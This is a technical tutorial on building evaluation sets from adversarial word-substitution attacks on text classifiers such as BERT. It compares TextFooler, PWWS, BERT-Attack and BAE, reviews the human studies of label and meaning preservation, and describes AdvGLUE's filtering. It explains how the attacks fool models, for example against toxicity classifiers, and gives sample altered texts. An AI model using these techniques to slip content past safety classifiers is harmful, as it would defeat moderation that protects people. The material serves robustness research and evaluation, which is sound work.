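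The label figures matter most for an error set. If people give 15 of 100 altered SNLI pairs a different label, up to 15 of the "errors" may have the wrong label. Some of that disagreement is surely ordinary inconsistency, since people don't always agree about unaltered pairs either.

The average similarity score combines ambiguous and dissimilar ratings. Judges rated each altered text as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), so an average of 0.91 could mean that nine texts in 100 were dissimilar or that 18 were ambiguous. Morris et al. and Hauser et al. later asked raters directly whether the changes preserved meaning and got much less favourable answers.

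### Three faults

Jin and colleagues describe three kinds of mistake in TextFooler's output.

TextFooler can choose a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. For example, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" is related to "show" in the sense of giving evidence, but here "show" means display. Each word has a single vector for all its senses, so the table of neighbours doesn't separate them. The part-of-speech check allows the swap because both words are verbs, and TextAttack skips its sentence check because the sentence is only nine words long.

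TextFooler's replacements can also make a sentence ungrammatical. For example, it changed "A man with headphones is biking" to "A man with headphones is motorcycle". Jin and colleagues attribute this error to "biking" being both a noun and a verb. Even when the part of speech matches, the replacement can be the wrong form of the noun, as in another SNLI example, "The boys are in band garment".

Word replacements damage an error set most when they change the correct answer. For example, "a kid with red hat is running" entails "a kid is running". If TextFooler changes the second sentence to "a girl is running", the correct label becomes neutral, because the child could be a boy. A model that then answers "neutral" is right, but the attack records a failure.

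Whether a swap is harmless therefore depends on the task. Swapping "kid" and "girl" doesn't change the sentiment of most film reviews. Entailment often depends on such details, which may partly explain why SNLI had both the highest attack success rate and the lower label agreement.

### Other sources of replacement words

PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE also replace influential words until the label changes. They differ from TextFooler mainly in where they get the new words.

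PWWS ("probability weighted word saliency") takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. It also swaps names, as described in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019). If a sports article mentions a city, PWWS can replace the city's name with the most frequent place name that never occurs in the sports articles. A human reader would still label the article as sports, but its meaning has changed because it now reports something false.

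PWWS also orders its replacements differently. For each word *i*, it first finds the synonym that lowers the model's confidence in the correct label most and records the drop, Δ*P*ᵢ. It then computes

*H*ᵢ = Δ*P*ᵢ × exp(*S*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*S*ₖ)

where *S*ᵢ is the drop in confidence when an unknown word takes the place of word *i*, the same quantity as DeepWordBug's Replace-1. The words with the highest *H* go first. The weighting is mild. A word with *S* = 0.5 gets only about 1.65 times the weight of a word with *S* = 0, so the order depends largely on how much damage the best available synonym does. An influential word without a damaging synonym moves down the list, whereas TextFooler would try it early.

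WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS ignores these divisions when it picks replacements. In the review "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" fits the intended sense of "recommend", while "urge" is a synonym for a different sense. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, use this example and examine 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in AG's News items to fool BERT. Only 20.2% were synonyms for the sense used in the text, and 75.4% were synonyms for some other sense. These figures are approximate because a program identified the sense of each word, but its errors could not account for such a large difference.

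BERT-Attack and BAE get their candidates from BERT, which was trained to predict hidden words from their context and can therefore list likely words for any position in a sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word visible while BERT makes its predictions, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. This also lets BERT propose candidates for every position after processing the text only once. BERT doesn't separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack filters out antonyms with a dictionary.

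On IMDB, BERT-Attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy to 11.4%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler. BERT-Attack changed 4.4% of the words and used 454 queries per review. On SNLI, when both attacks edited the second sentence, TextFooler cut accuracy further, to 4.0% compared with 7.4% for BERT-Attack, but it changed more words. In one successful attack, BERT-Attack changed "i highly recommend it" to "i inordinately recommend it", and the classifier then labelled the review negative.

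*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the word and uses BERT to fill the gap. The result usually fits the sentence but may change its meaning, as when BERT replaces "good" with "bad" in "the food was good". BAE therefore checks that the new sentence is similar to the original, and also checks the part of speech of replacements. It can also insert new words next to influential ones.

BAE uses context to choose replacements, which makes them read more naturally than TextFooler's. For example, TextFooler turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE produced the grammatical "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". On two datasets, raters gave BAE's replacements about 3.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.2 and 3.4 for TextFooler's.

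BAE's replacements read as better English than TextFooler's but were less effective at fooling BERT. On movie reviews, they left BERT with 44.1% accuracy, while TextFooler left it with 30.7%. Combining replacements with insertions lowered BAE's figure to 19.2%. Jin and colleagues reported a much lower accuracy of 11.5% for TextFooler against BERT on movie reviews, so the name of an attack is not enough to predict how strong a given run will be.

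Chiang and Lee also compared the candidate words before any checks. They took words that TextFooler had replaced in AG's News and tallied each method's top 30 suggestions for them.

| Average number out of 30 | Counter-fitted vectors (TextFooler) | BERT, word visible (BERT-Attack) | BERT, word hidden (BAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, right sense | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Synonyms, wrong sense | 1.01 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
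| Antonyms | 0 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Other forms of the same word | 1.55 | 1.19 | 0.57 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 27.99 | 28.93 |

Chiang and Lee assign the two BERT methods to the opposite attacks, but the table follows the papers that introduced the attacks. Counter-fitting kept antonyms out, as intended. WordNet is a strict standard for synonyms, so some of the 27 or more remaining words may be acceptable in context, but Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to rate them. Even so, all three attacks depend heavily on their constraints to remove unsuitable words.

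### Comparing the four attacks

Hauser and colleagues ran all four attacks through TextAttack on the same two BERT classifiers. They then repeated the test for PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE, adding TextFooler's minimum word similarity of 0.5.

| Attack success rate | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, own constraints | 85.0% | 65.0% | 79.4% | 14.3% |
| Yelp, own constraints | 90.5% | 92.2% | 93.5% | 31.5% |
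| AG's News, minimum word similarity 0.5 | 85.0% | 16.4% | 20.7% | 0.3% |
| Yelp, minimum word similarity 0.5 | 90.5% | 33.3% | 49.5% | 0.4% |

BAE and BERT-Attack both use BERT's predictions, but their success rates differ widely. The main difference between the attacks is how similar each altered text must be to the original. BAE requires a sentence similarity of 0.936 in this version, while BERT-Attack requires only 0.2. Garg and Ramakrishnan used 0.8 in their own tests, which probably helps explain why BAE did much better there.

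TextFooler comes out ahead in the lower half of the table, but the comparison favors it. The added rule measures similarity with the same word vectors TextFooler uses to pick its candidates, so the rule doesn't hurt its results. The other attacks have few candidates that pass both this rule and their existing ones. The drop shows how much PWWS and BERT-Attack depended on words that are far from the originals by TextFooler's measure, but it doesn't show that TextFooler is better at finding errors.

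### Looser constraints, not a better search

The same problem affected the original claim that TextFooler was an improvement. Jin and colleagues compared it with a 2018 attack by Alzantot and colleagues that uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines altered texts and keeps the most promising ones. Against one SNLI model, TextFooler succeeded on 95.8% of texts and the genetic attack on 70.0%. But the genetic attack required a word similarity of at least 0.75, compared with 0.5 for TextFooler, so it had fewer replacement words to choose from.

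Morris and colleagues distinguished between the two explanations by giving both search methods the same constraints. They attacked a BERT classifier on 1,000 movie reviews, once with TextFooler's usual constraints and once with much stricter ones.

| Constraints | Search method | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
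| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | TextFooler's | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Stricter | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search succeeded more often under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's higher success rate in the earlier comparison came from its looser constraints. The two search methods' success rates differ by less than four percentage points, while tightening the constraints lowers both rates by more than 80 points.

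The genetic search also needs about 42 times as many queries under TextFooler's constraints and about 160 times as many under the stricter ones. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), a benchmark of search algorithms for text attacks, therefore compares them in two ways, once with the same set of possible changes and once with the same number of queries.

TextFooler's simpler search is usually the better choice for collecting errors. It could attack about 40 reviews with the queries that the genetic search uses on one. If there are plenty of seed texts, it matters little that TextFooler fails on a few that the slower genetic search could turn into errors, unless those are the cases of interest.

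## Checking that an altered text keeps its label and meaning

An attack can record a failure when the model is right, as in the example where "kid" became "girl". This also happens in sentiment classification. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, a film review praised "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue". TextFooler changed "powerful" to "pompous" and "intrigue" to "plots", BERT's answer changed from positive to negative, and the attack counted this as a success. Many readers would also call the altered review negative. If it went into an error set with its old label, every model that classified it correctly would be marked wrong.

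People have to check the altered texts before anyone counts the model's errors, and they can check three things. Label preservation means that people still give the altered text the seed text's correct label. Meaning preservation means that people agree the two texts say the same thing, which is usually a stricter test. Naturalness is how much the altered text seems to readers like something a person wrote.

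An altered text can pass one test and fail another. Chiang and Lee reprint a news item about the poisoning of the Ukrainian politician Viktor Yushchenko, in which PWWS changed "around the world" to "around the cosmos" and replaced the "blood" that a scientist analysed with "lineage". The topic is still World, so the label is still correct, but the item now says something false. Replacing "good" with "bad" leaves a text that reads well but reverses its label. In rare cases, a change preserves the meaning but makes the label wrong. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern English from Shakespeare's, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label.

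The altered texts in every error set need to keep their original labels. They also need to keep their meaning if the set is supposed to show that a model treats equivalent texts differently, and to read naturally if it is supposed to show how the model handles ordinary writing.

### Asking people about meaning

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful TextFooler examples from each of three review datasets and collected ten ratings per example on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw the seed text and the altered text side by side, with the differences highlighted. They rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, slightly above "not sure" and below the minimum average of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed.

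Jin and colleagues' judges gave much higher ratings, averaging 0.91 out of 1 for film reviews, but they were rating similarity. Morris and colleagues argue that asking about similarity makes the attack look better than it is, because two texts that share most of their words look similar even when they mean different things. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different raters and examples, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole difference in ratings.

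The raters often disagreed. On average, 5.09 of the ten chose the most popular of the five answers, compared with about 3.8 if they had answered at random. This measure overstates disagreement because it treats "agree" and "strongly agree" as different answers, but the result still suggests that one person's rating of one text is unreliable.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's constraints until people agreed that the meaning survived. These became the stricter constraints in their comparison of search methods. They raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.90, based on ratings of word pairs. For the sentence check, they switched to a version of BERT trained to judge similarity. They generated examples at five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 from each. The average rating reached "agree" at 0.98. They also added LanguageTool, an open-source grammar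 checker, and named the new attack TFAdjusted.

| | Movie reviews | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating (1 to 5), TextFooler | 3.37 | 3.41 | 3.05 |
| Meaning rating (1 to 5), TFAdjusted | 4.18 | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Attack success rate, TextFooler | 86.6% | 85.0% | 93.2% |
| Attack success rate, TFAdjusted | 10.6% | 13.9% | 5.3% |

The word-similarity threshold lowered TFAdjusted's success rate the most. On movie reviews, the rate would have been 52.9% without that threshold, 28.7% without the sentence threshold, and 11.6% without the grammar check.

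The 10.6% does not measure the share of reviews that have a valid adversarial example. Hauser and colleagues point out that a threshold set where the average replacement is rated "agree" also rejects good replacements that score lower. TFAdjusted blocked the change from "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which had fooled BERT and would probably be acceptable to most readers. It allowed "clever bits" to become "clever traits", which is worse English and arguably a different claim.

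Strict thresholds also yield fewer adversarial examples from the same seed texts. From 9,595 movie reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 and TFAdjusted produced 825. If only the labels need to be right, it may be better to run the looser attack and have people remove the mislabeled examples.

### From single replacements to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues thought that raters comparing two long texts don't pay attention to details, so they asked about one replacement at a time. For each of four attacks, they took 100 replacements, showed each one highlighted in an 11-word stretch of text, and had five workers rate on a seven-point scale whether the change preserved the meaning.

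| | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (1 to 7) | 3.47 | 2.70 | 2.55 | 1.85 |
| Replacements rated above 5 ("somewhat agree") | 24% | 13% | 7% | 3% |
| Replacements rated above 6 ("agree") | 12% | 6% | 3% | 2% |

When raters saw only the two words, 21% of PWWS's pairs scored above 5, compared with 22% of TextFooler's. PWWS's score fell once raters saw the context, which fits Chiang and Lee's finding that most of its replacements are synonyms for the wrong sense of the word.

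Most adversarial examples contain several replacements. Hauser and colleagues call an example valid only if every replacement in it is acceptable. If *q* is the share of single replacements that people accept, and *p*(*i*) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly *i* words, they estimate

share of valid examples ≈ Σᵢ *p*(*i*) × *q*ⁱ

With *q* = 0.24, an example with one changed word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 5.8% for two words, 1.4% for three and 0.3% for four. Weighting these chances by how often TextFooler changes each number of words gives an average of about 4%.

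The paper doesn't give the *p*(*i*) values, but they can be roughly estimated from another of its figures. In a larger collection of TextFooler examples, 26% of those from Yelp and 11% of those from AG's News changed only one or two words. If half of these changed one word and half changed two, they contribute 3.9 percentage points on Yelp and 1.6 on AG's News. Examples with three or more changes can add at most about one more point on either dataset. So the 4% comes mainly from a minority of lightly edited texts, and the formula gives almost no weight to the rest.

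The formula also assumes that the replacements in a text are independent, so that one being acceptable doesn't change the chance that the next one is. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false but argue that it makes their 4% figure too high.

One reason is that TextFooler uses its gentler rule for the last replacement, which should therefore be better than the others. In a long edit, this makes the formula too generous, because one good replacement among several bad ones raises the average *q* without making the text acceptable. But in a one-word edit, the only replacement is also the last one, so it should be better than average, and the formula is too harsh. Since one-word edits supply most of the 4%, the formula may well be too harsh overall.

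The other reason is that people are less likely to accept a text with many changes, even if they would accept each change separately. This is reasonable, but Hauser and colleagues present it as an assumption and didn't test it.

A further effect, which they don't discuss, would raise the estimate. Some texts are probably easier to alter well than others, for instance because their important words have close synonyms. Acceptable replacements would then cluster in the same texts. Suppose that people accept 48% of replacements in half the texts and none in the other half. The overall share is still 24%, but the chance that a whole text is valid roughly doubles for two changes and is eight times as high for four:

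| Words changed | Independent replacements | Clustered replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 2.7% |

Any variation of this kind between texts raises the estimate, because the average of *q*ⁱ is never smaller than the average *q* raised to the power *i*. In the extreme case, where each text's replacements are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, 24% of texts would be valid no matter how many words were changed. The strength of the clustering is unknown, and measuring it would take a study in which people rate every replacement in the same texts.

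The 24% is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 replacements, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 17% to 33%. The 4% estimate could be several times too low, so it is best read as "a small minority". Still, as many as a quarter of TextFooler's examples would meet this standard only if the clustering were extreme.

### Asking people for the label

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) reported a far more favourable figure for TextFooler in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They used TextAttack to run nine word-replacement attacks against sentiment classifiers and showed the resulting texts to 378 adults, about half of them recruited through a paid survey platform. The texts were film and business reviews of at most 50 words.

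Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time and in mixed order. For each text they chose a sentiment label, rated how clear the meaning was, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Nobody saw both versions of a text at this stage. Later, participants saw four other altered texts next to their originals and rated from 1 to 4 whether the meaning was preserved.

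| | Right sentiment label | Suspected of alteration | Clarity (1 to 4) | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | n/a |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 |

People gave TextFooler's texts the right label almost as often as unaltered ones, with an observed drop of three points. That figure rests on 192 judgements of TextFooler's texts and has a margin of error of about five points, so the real drop could be somewhat larger or zero. The sample was also demanding, because the researchers chose texts with different amounts of alteration, and more than three quarters of those judgements were of texts with over a fifth of the words changed.

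Dyrmishi and colleagues' 85.9% and Hauser and colleagues' 4% are compatible because they measure different things. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked whether readers could still tell praise from complaint, while Hauser and colleagues required every replacement to preserve the meaning. A review with five approving words can lose two and still be clearly positive, but a single replacement that changes the meaning is enough to fail the stricter test.

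Dyrmishi and colleagues' study found both results. The participants who labelled TextFooler's texts so well rated how well those texts kept their meaning at only 2.47 out of 4, between "somehow" and "almost". Changing more words lowered the meaning ratings and made texts look more suspicious, but had no measurable effect on whether people chose the right label.

An altered text can look natural without keeping its label. Participants suspected BAE's texts less often than those of the other three attacks in the table, but chose the right label only 55.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A sentiment error set built from BAE's output would be nearly useless without human filtering.

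A text can often change without losing its sentiment label. *AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a paper on an attack that inserts phrases, compared sentiment classification with question matching, where the label records whether two questions mean the same thing. For each task, three workers labeled every version of 200 sampled seed texts, and the majority answer was used.

| Majority answer matches the recorded label | IMDB reviews | Question pairs |
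|---|---|---|
| Seed texts | 88.0% | 85.0% |
| TextFooler's versions | 84.0% | 71.5% |

In Shao and colleagues' tests, TextFooler lowered scores by four points on the reviews and 13.5 on the question pairs. Changing "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer", for example, can make two matching questions differ in meaning. Shao and colleagues had an interest in the result because they were comparing TextFooler with their own attack, but Jin and colleagues' figures also show lower label agreement for entailment than for reviews.

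A model that answered exactly as the majority of people did would therefore score only 71.5% on the altered question pairs, and the other 28.5% would look like model errors. About half of these apparent errors would exist before the attack, because people also disagreed with 15% of the recorded labels on the seed texts.

### Do readers notice?

The two studies that asked people to spot altered texts got similar results. In Morris and colleagues' test on movie reviews, people judged 57% of TextFooler's texts and 18.6% of the originals to be computer-altered. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 61.5% and 21.4%. In the Morris test, people guessed right 69.2% of the time with TextFooler and 58.8% with TFAdjusted, which has stricter constraints, while random guessing would give 50%.

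In both studies, people knew some texts had been altered and were looking for the changes. Someone skimming restaurant reviews would presumably notice fewer of them.

### Misspelt texts

There is less evidence on whether misspelled text keeps its label and meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues excluded character-level attacks because readers spot them easily, and their survey of earlier work lists no human evaluation for DeepWordBug.

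Five volunteers judged 100 altered prompts for *PromptRobust* (2023), which tests large language models on altered instructions. They accepted at least 85% of the prompts as equivalent to the originals, and the attacks used included character-level ones. The figure may not apply to reviews or other texts, because prompts are a different kind of text and the researchers had tuned the attacks to preserve meaning.

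In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) checked questions from standard benchmarks that had been altered with typos, deleted stop words, and merged and split words. They call such changes "semantics-preserving", but their criterion is label preservation, meaning that the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. Across all the cases they judged, 99.8% kept the crucial information.

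Brittlebench places its typos at random, however, while DeepWordBug misspells the words that most affect the attacked model's prediction. Those words may also matter most to a reader. Misspelling "not" or "bad" can leave a short review with no clear sentiment, so texts altered by DeepWordBug still need their own check.

### What automatic checks miss

Similarity scores and grammar checkers are useful for removing obviously bad texts with little effort. Chiang and Lee tested how well these checks separate good replacements from bad ones in AG's News items that TextFooler had altered.

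They first tested word similarity, using the same counter-fitted vectors as TextFooler. For each kind of bad replacement, they calculated how well a similarity threshold could separate it from synonyms in the right sense, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Antonyms scored 0.98, so the threshold removes them reliably. Synonyms for the wrong sense scored only 0.63. Other forms of the same word, such as "compares" for "compare", scored 0.43, so they tend to be rated more similar to the original than true synonyms are. Raising the threshold therefore favours these word forms, most of which break the grammar.

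Sentence similarity was worse at detecting changes in meaning. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms, the similarity to the seed text fell about as much as when they used synonyms. Replacing up to ten words in an item with random common words still left the average similarity at roughly 0.8 or higher. A high score mostly reflects how many words the two texts share.

LanguageTool often misses ungrammatical word forms. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form, but LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per item. TFAdjusted relies on this checker, and TFAdjusted's high similarity thresholds favour these word forms, so its examples often contain wrong verb forms that pass all three constraints.

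Dyrmishi and colleagues likewise found that LanguageTool flagged errors in 17.7% of altered texts, while people who could see the originals reported new errors in 40.6%. Their results also suggest that grammar errors make readers suspicious, although they conclude the opposite, apparently because they read the "yes" and "no" columns the wrong way round. Participants answered whether a text respects grammar rules, so "no" means that it contains an error. They suspected 73.0% of the altered texts in the "no" column and 44.6% of those in the "yes" column.

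The results for individual attacks support this explanation. When people compared the two versions, they found that BERT-Attack added errors most often, but it has the lowest listed error rate when people saw only the altered text. CLARE, another attack that uses a language model, ranks lowest in the comparison and highest when people saw only the altered text.

### Language models as annotators

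Human checking is slow, and many researchers now give part of it to a language model. In Brittlebench, a model judged 100 items for each combination of benchmark and alteration. Three experts also labelled 35 items for each combination that included one of the four riskiest alterations, which let the researchers compare the model's judgements with the experts'.

Romanou and colleagues also checked paraphrases in this way and report agreement as kappa. If two annotators agree on a share *a* of the texts, and would agree on a share *c* by chance, then

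*κ* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

For example, two people who agree on 90% of reviews when chance would give 50% have a kappa of 0.8. On paraphrases, the experts had a kappa of 0.781 with one another, and the model had 0.678 with the experts, so the model was usable as an annotator but could not quite replace an expert.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes a formal test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test measures agreement within a group of annotators using Krippendorff's alpha, which is also corrected for chance but works for any number of annotators, and checks whether the model's presence changes that agreement. Passing requires evidence that the change is smaller than a margin set in advance. An ordinary significance test would be too lenient because it can easily miss a real difference when there are few texts.

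A model used as an annotator would have to pass such a test on altered texts, not just ordinary ones, because the alteration can mislead it as well as the attacked model. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, GPT-4o's performance at judging long answers fell by 9% to 10% after DeepWordBug had altered them.

If a model labels the altered texts and researchers discard every text on which its answer differs from the seed label, the finished set is biased in that model's favor. This filter removes the texts whose label really changed, but also those that fooled the model. The model then scores 100% on the set, and similar models will probably do well too. It is safer to use the model for sorting, have people check a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected texts, and leave the model out of any comparison based on the set.

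### A working procedure

The studies suggest asking about each property separately, with a different display for each.

| Property | What annotators see | What they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Label | One text alone, altered or unaltered | The task's own question, with an added "can't tell" |
| Meaning | Both versions, with changes highlighted | Whether the changes preserve the meaning, from 1 to 5 |
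| Naturalness | One text alone, altered or unaltered | Whether a person wrote it or a computer altered it |

Annotators should answer the label question first, and none should label both versions of the same text. Otherwise they may remember the original and fill in what the alteration removed. The "can't tell" option matters most when there are only two labels, because annotators guessing at an unreadable text will still pick the right label about half the time.

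Annotators should label the seed texts as well. Shao and colleagues' majority votes matched the recorded labels on only 85% to 88% of unaltered texts. If the mismatches were only careless, independent slips, three annotators who are each right 88.8% of the time would produce a correct majority about 96% of the time. The mismatches that remain after voting therefore probably come from ambiguous texts or wrong labels in the dataset, which more annotators won't fix. The simplest remedy is to keep an example only if the majority gives both the original and the altered text the recorded label.

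Three annotators are a reasonable minimum for checking labels, with two more for texts on which they disagree. Meaning ratings vary more, so they need at least five raters, the number Hauser and colleagues used, and preferably ten, as in Morris and colleagues' study. An average rating of 4 out of 5 is a sensible cut-off. Ten ratings for each of 1,000 examples would cost $600 before fees at the six cents per rating that Morris and colleagues paid in 2020.

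A few questions with obvious answers help identify workers who have misunderstood the task or aren't paying attention. In Hauser and colleagues' first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the sentence. The researchers added an explanation of the task and used pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" for this purpose.

A kappa or alpha of around 0.8 across the whole set is a realistic target for the label question, given what Brittlebench's experts achieved. A much lower value usually means that the instructions or the texts are unclear. Kappa can also be low because almost every text passes. If two annotators each reject 5% of texts and agree on 92%, their kappa is only about 0.16, so reports should include raw agreement too. Requiring unanimity would be a mistake, because it removes hard but valid texts along with the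 bad ones.

When a set is too large to check in full, checking a random sample gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong. If 15% of 200 checked examples have wrong labels, the true rate is probably between 10% and 20%. A difference of a few points between two models on the unchecked set could then come entirely from bad labels.

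## Assembling the error set

To assemble an error set, the builder first chooses seed texts, models to attack and attacks to run, then stores the results and filters them automatically. After annotation, the builder balances the surviving examples and splits them into development and test sets.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) followed this order in *Adversarial GLUE*, which introduced the error set AdvGLUE. It contains altered texts for five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. In SST-2, a model classifies the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. In QQP, it judges whether two questions mean the same thing, and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question. MNLI (also called MultiNLI) and RTE are entailment tasks.

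### Seed texts and a worked count

The seed texts supply the subject matter and the correct answers. Wang and colleagues took their seed texts from GLUE's development sets, which model builders use to check their progress. They sampled 1,000 texts each from QQP, QNLI and MNLI, and used the full development sets for the two smaller tasks.

The choice of seeds also determines which mistakes the set can contain. For abuse detection, *TCAB* attacked only toxic comments that the classifier had correctly flagged, because few attackers want harmless comments flagged. That part of the dataset therefore contains missed abuse but no false alarms, so a model that labeled every comment toxic would get a perfect score.

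The attack itself narrows the seeds further. When Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on 1,000 movie reviews, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, which gives these counts:

| Outcome | Reviews |
|---|---|
| BERT already wrong, so no attack | 140 |
| BERT right, attack succeeded | 745 |
| BERT right, attack failed | 115 |

The error set is the 745 altered reviews. It leaves out the 140 errors that BERT made on unaltered reviews, which are the only natural errors in the table. Anyone who wants natural errors in the set has to add them separately and mark them as such.

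### Models and attacks

Attacking one model produces a set of that model's failures. If the builder attacks several models, they can keep every text that fooled at least one of them or only the texts that fooled all of them. Wang and colleagues attacked BERT, RoBERTa (a later version of BERT trained on more text) and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.

The attacked model can also be a stand-in for the model of interest. *LFQA-HP-1M* used ModernBERT as a stand-in for GPT-4o. DeepWordBug fooled ModernBERT on 25% of the test items, and TextFooler fooled it on 15.6%.

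Using several attacks widens the range of failures, since a set made only with TextFooler can't reveal anything about typos. AdvGLUE draws on 14 sources:

- Five attacks change words. TextBugger supplies misspellings, while TextFooler, BERT-Attack and SememePSO supply replacements. CompAttack combines both kinds of change and needs white-box access.
- Three attacks rewrite whole sentences.
- Two methods add distractions, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true".
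- Four sources contain examples that people wrote or generated from templates.

DeepWordBug is not among them.

### What to store

The record of each successful attack should include the seed text, its correct label, the attack and its settings, and the attacked model. Evaluators who reuse the altered text on another model need the seed text to tell whether the alteration caused a failure, because that model might also fail on the original.

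An attack's name doesn't specify the settings used to run it. Wang and colleagues describe running TextFooler with a minimum similarity of 0.8 for sentiment, to keep synonyms close to the original words, and with the default of 0.7 for the other tasks. A higher minimum leaves fewer replacement words to choose from, so the two settings are in effect different attacks.

Failed attempts are worth storing too. The 115 reviews that BERT still classified correctly are needed to calculate the success rate and are useful for testing programs that detect altered text.

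### Filtering and annotation in AdvGLUE

Wang and colleagues first applied a transfer filter, which kept an example only if it fooled all three attacked models. They then dropped word-level examples with more than 15% of their words changed, so a 16-word review could have at most two changed words.

The transfer filter favours weaknesses that models share and discards those specific to one model, even when they are real. It can also let in examples with wrong labels. If an attack changes the correct answer, as when "kid" became "girl", every good model should change its answer too, so the example passes the filter. People therefore have to annotate the examples after filtering.

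To qualify as annotators, workers had to label at least 85% of 20 unaltered examples correctly. Of about 100 workers per task, 70 qualified for SST-2 but only 33 for MNLI. Five annotators then labelled each altered example, which stayed in the set if at least four of them chose the original label.

The table gives attack success rates before and after all this filtering. The second figure counts only the examples that survived.

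| Task | TextFooler, before | TextFooler, after | TextBugger, before | TextBugger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.4% | 9.0% | 88.1% | 8.9% |
| MNLI | 61.5% | 1.6% | 69.4% | 8.9% |
| RTE | 75.7% | 8.1% | 85.9% | 10.0% |
| QNLI | 67.0% | 2.9% | 82.5% | 5.9% |
| QQP | 48.6% | 1.7% | 57.9% | 5.9% |

TextBugger did better than TextFooler on every task except SST-2, where they were level.

### Were 90% of the examples invalid?

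According to the abstract of *Adversarial GLUE*, around 90% of the generated examples change the original meaning or mislead human annotators. The paper's own breakdown doesn't support this. These are the figures for TextFooler and TextBugger on two of the tasks:

| Share of successful attacks | TextFooler, SST-2 | TextBugger, SST-2 | TextFooler, MNLI | TextBugger, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't fool all three models | 63.6% | 64.9% | 43.2% | 42.6% |
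| Changed too many words | 11.1% | 22.4% | 45.9% | 37.7% |
| Too little agreement among annotators | 10.6% | 2.3% | 6.4% | 5.5% |
| Annotators chose a different label | 5.4% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Kept | 9.4% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

The 90% is roughly the share of examples that all the filters removed together. Wang and colleagues write that 60% to 80% of examples dropped out because they transferred poorly or had too many changed words. Their detailed figures for the five word-level attacks are slightly higher, at 77% to 85% depending on the task. No annotator saw those examples, and an example that fools BERT but not RoBERTa can still be valid.

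In the paper, annotators rejected 53% to 71% of the examples they saw. This removed only 10% to 14% of the successful attacks because few examples reached annotation.

That rejection rate may not hold for the unchecked examples. The limit on changed words should have made the checked examples better than average, but the transfer filter may have made them worse by letting through texts whose correct answer had changed.

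The four-out-of-five rule would also reject many unaltered texts. Qualified annotators correctly labeled 89.2% of unaltered SST-2 texts and 80.4% of unaltered MNLI pairs. If their mistakes were independent, the rule would reject about 9% of the SST-2 texts and 25% of the MNLI pairs.

The breakdown also explains TextBugger's advantage. On MNLI, annotators accepted about 65% of the TextBugger examples and 22% of TextFooler's. On SST-2 the shares were 78% and 37%, but the limit on changed words had already removed twice as many of TextBugger's examples as of TextFooler's. People can usually understand a sentence with a typo, but a bad synonym may leave them unsure of the meaning.

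### Filtering with models in TaeBench

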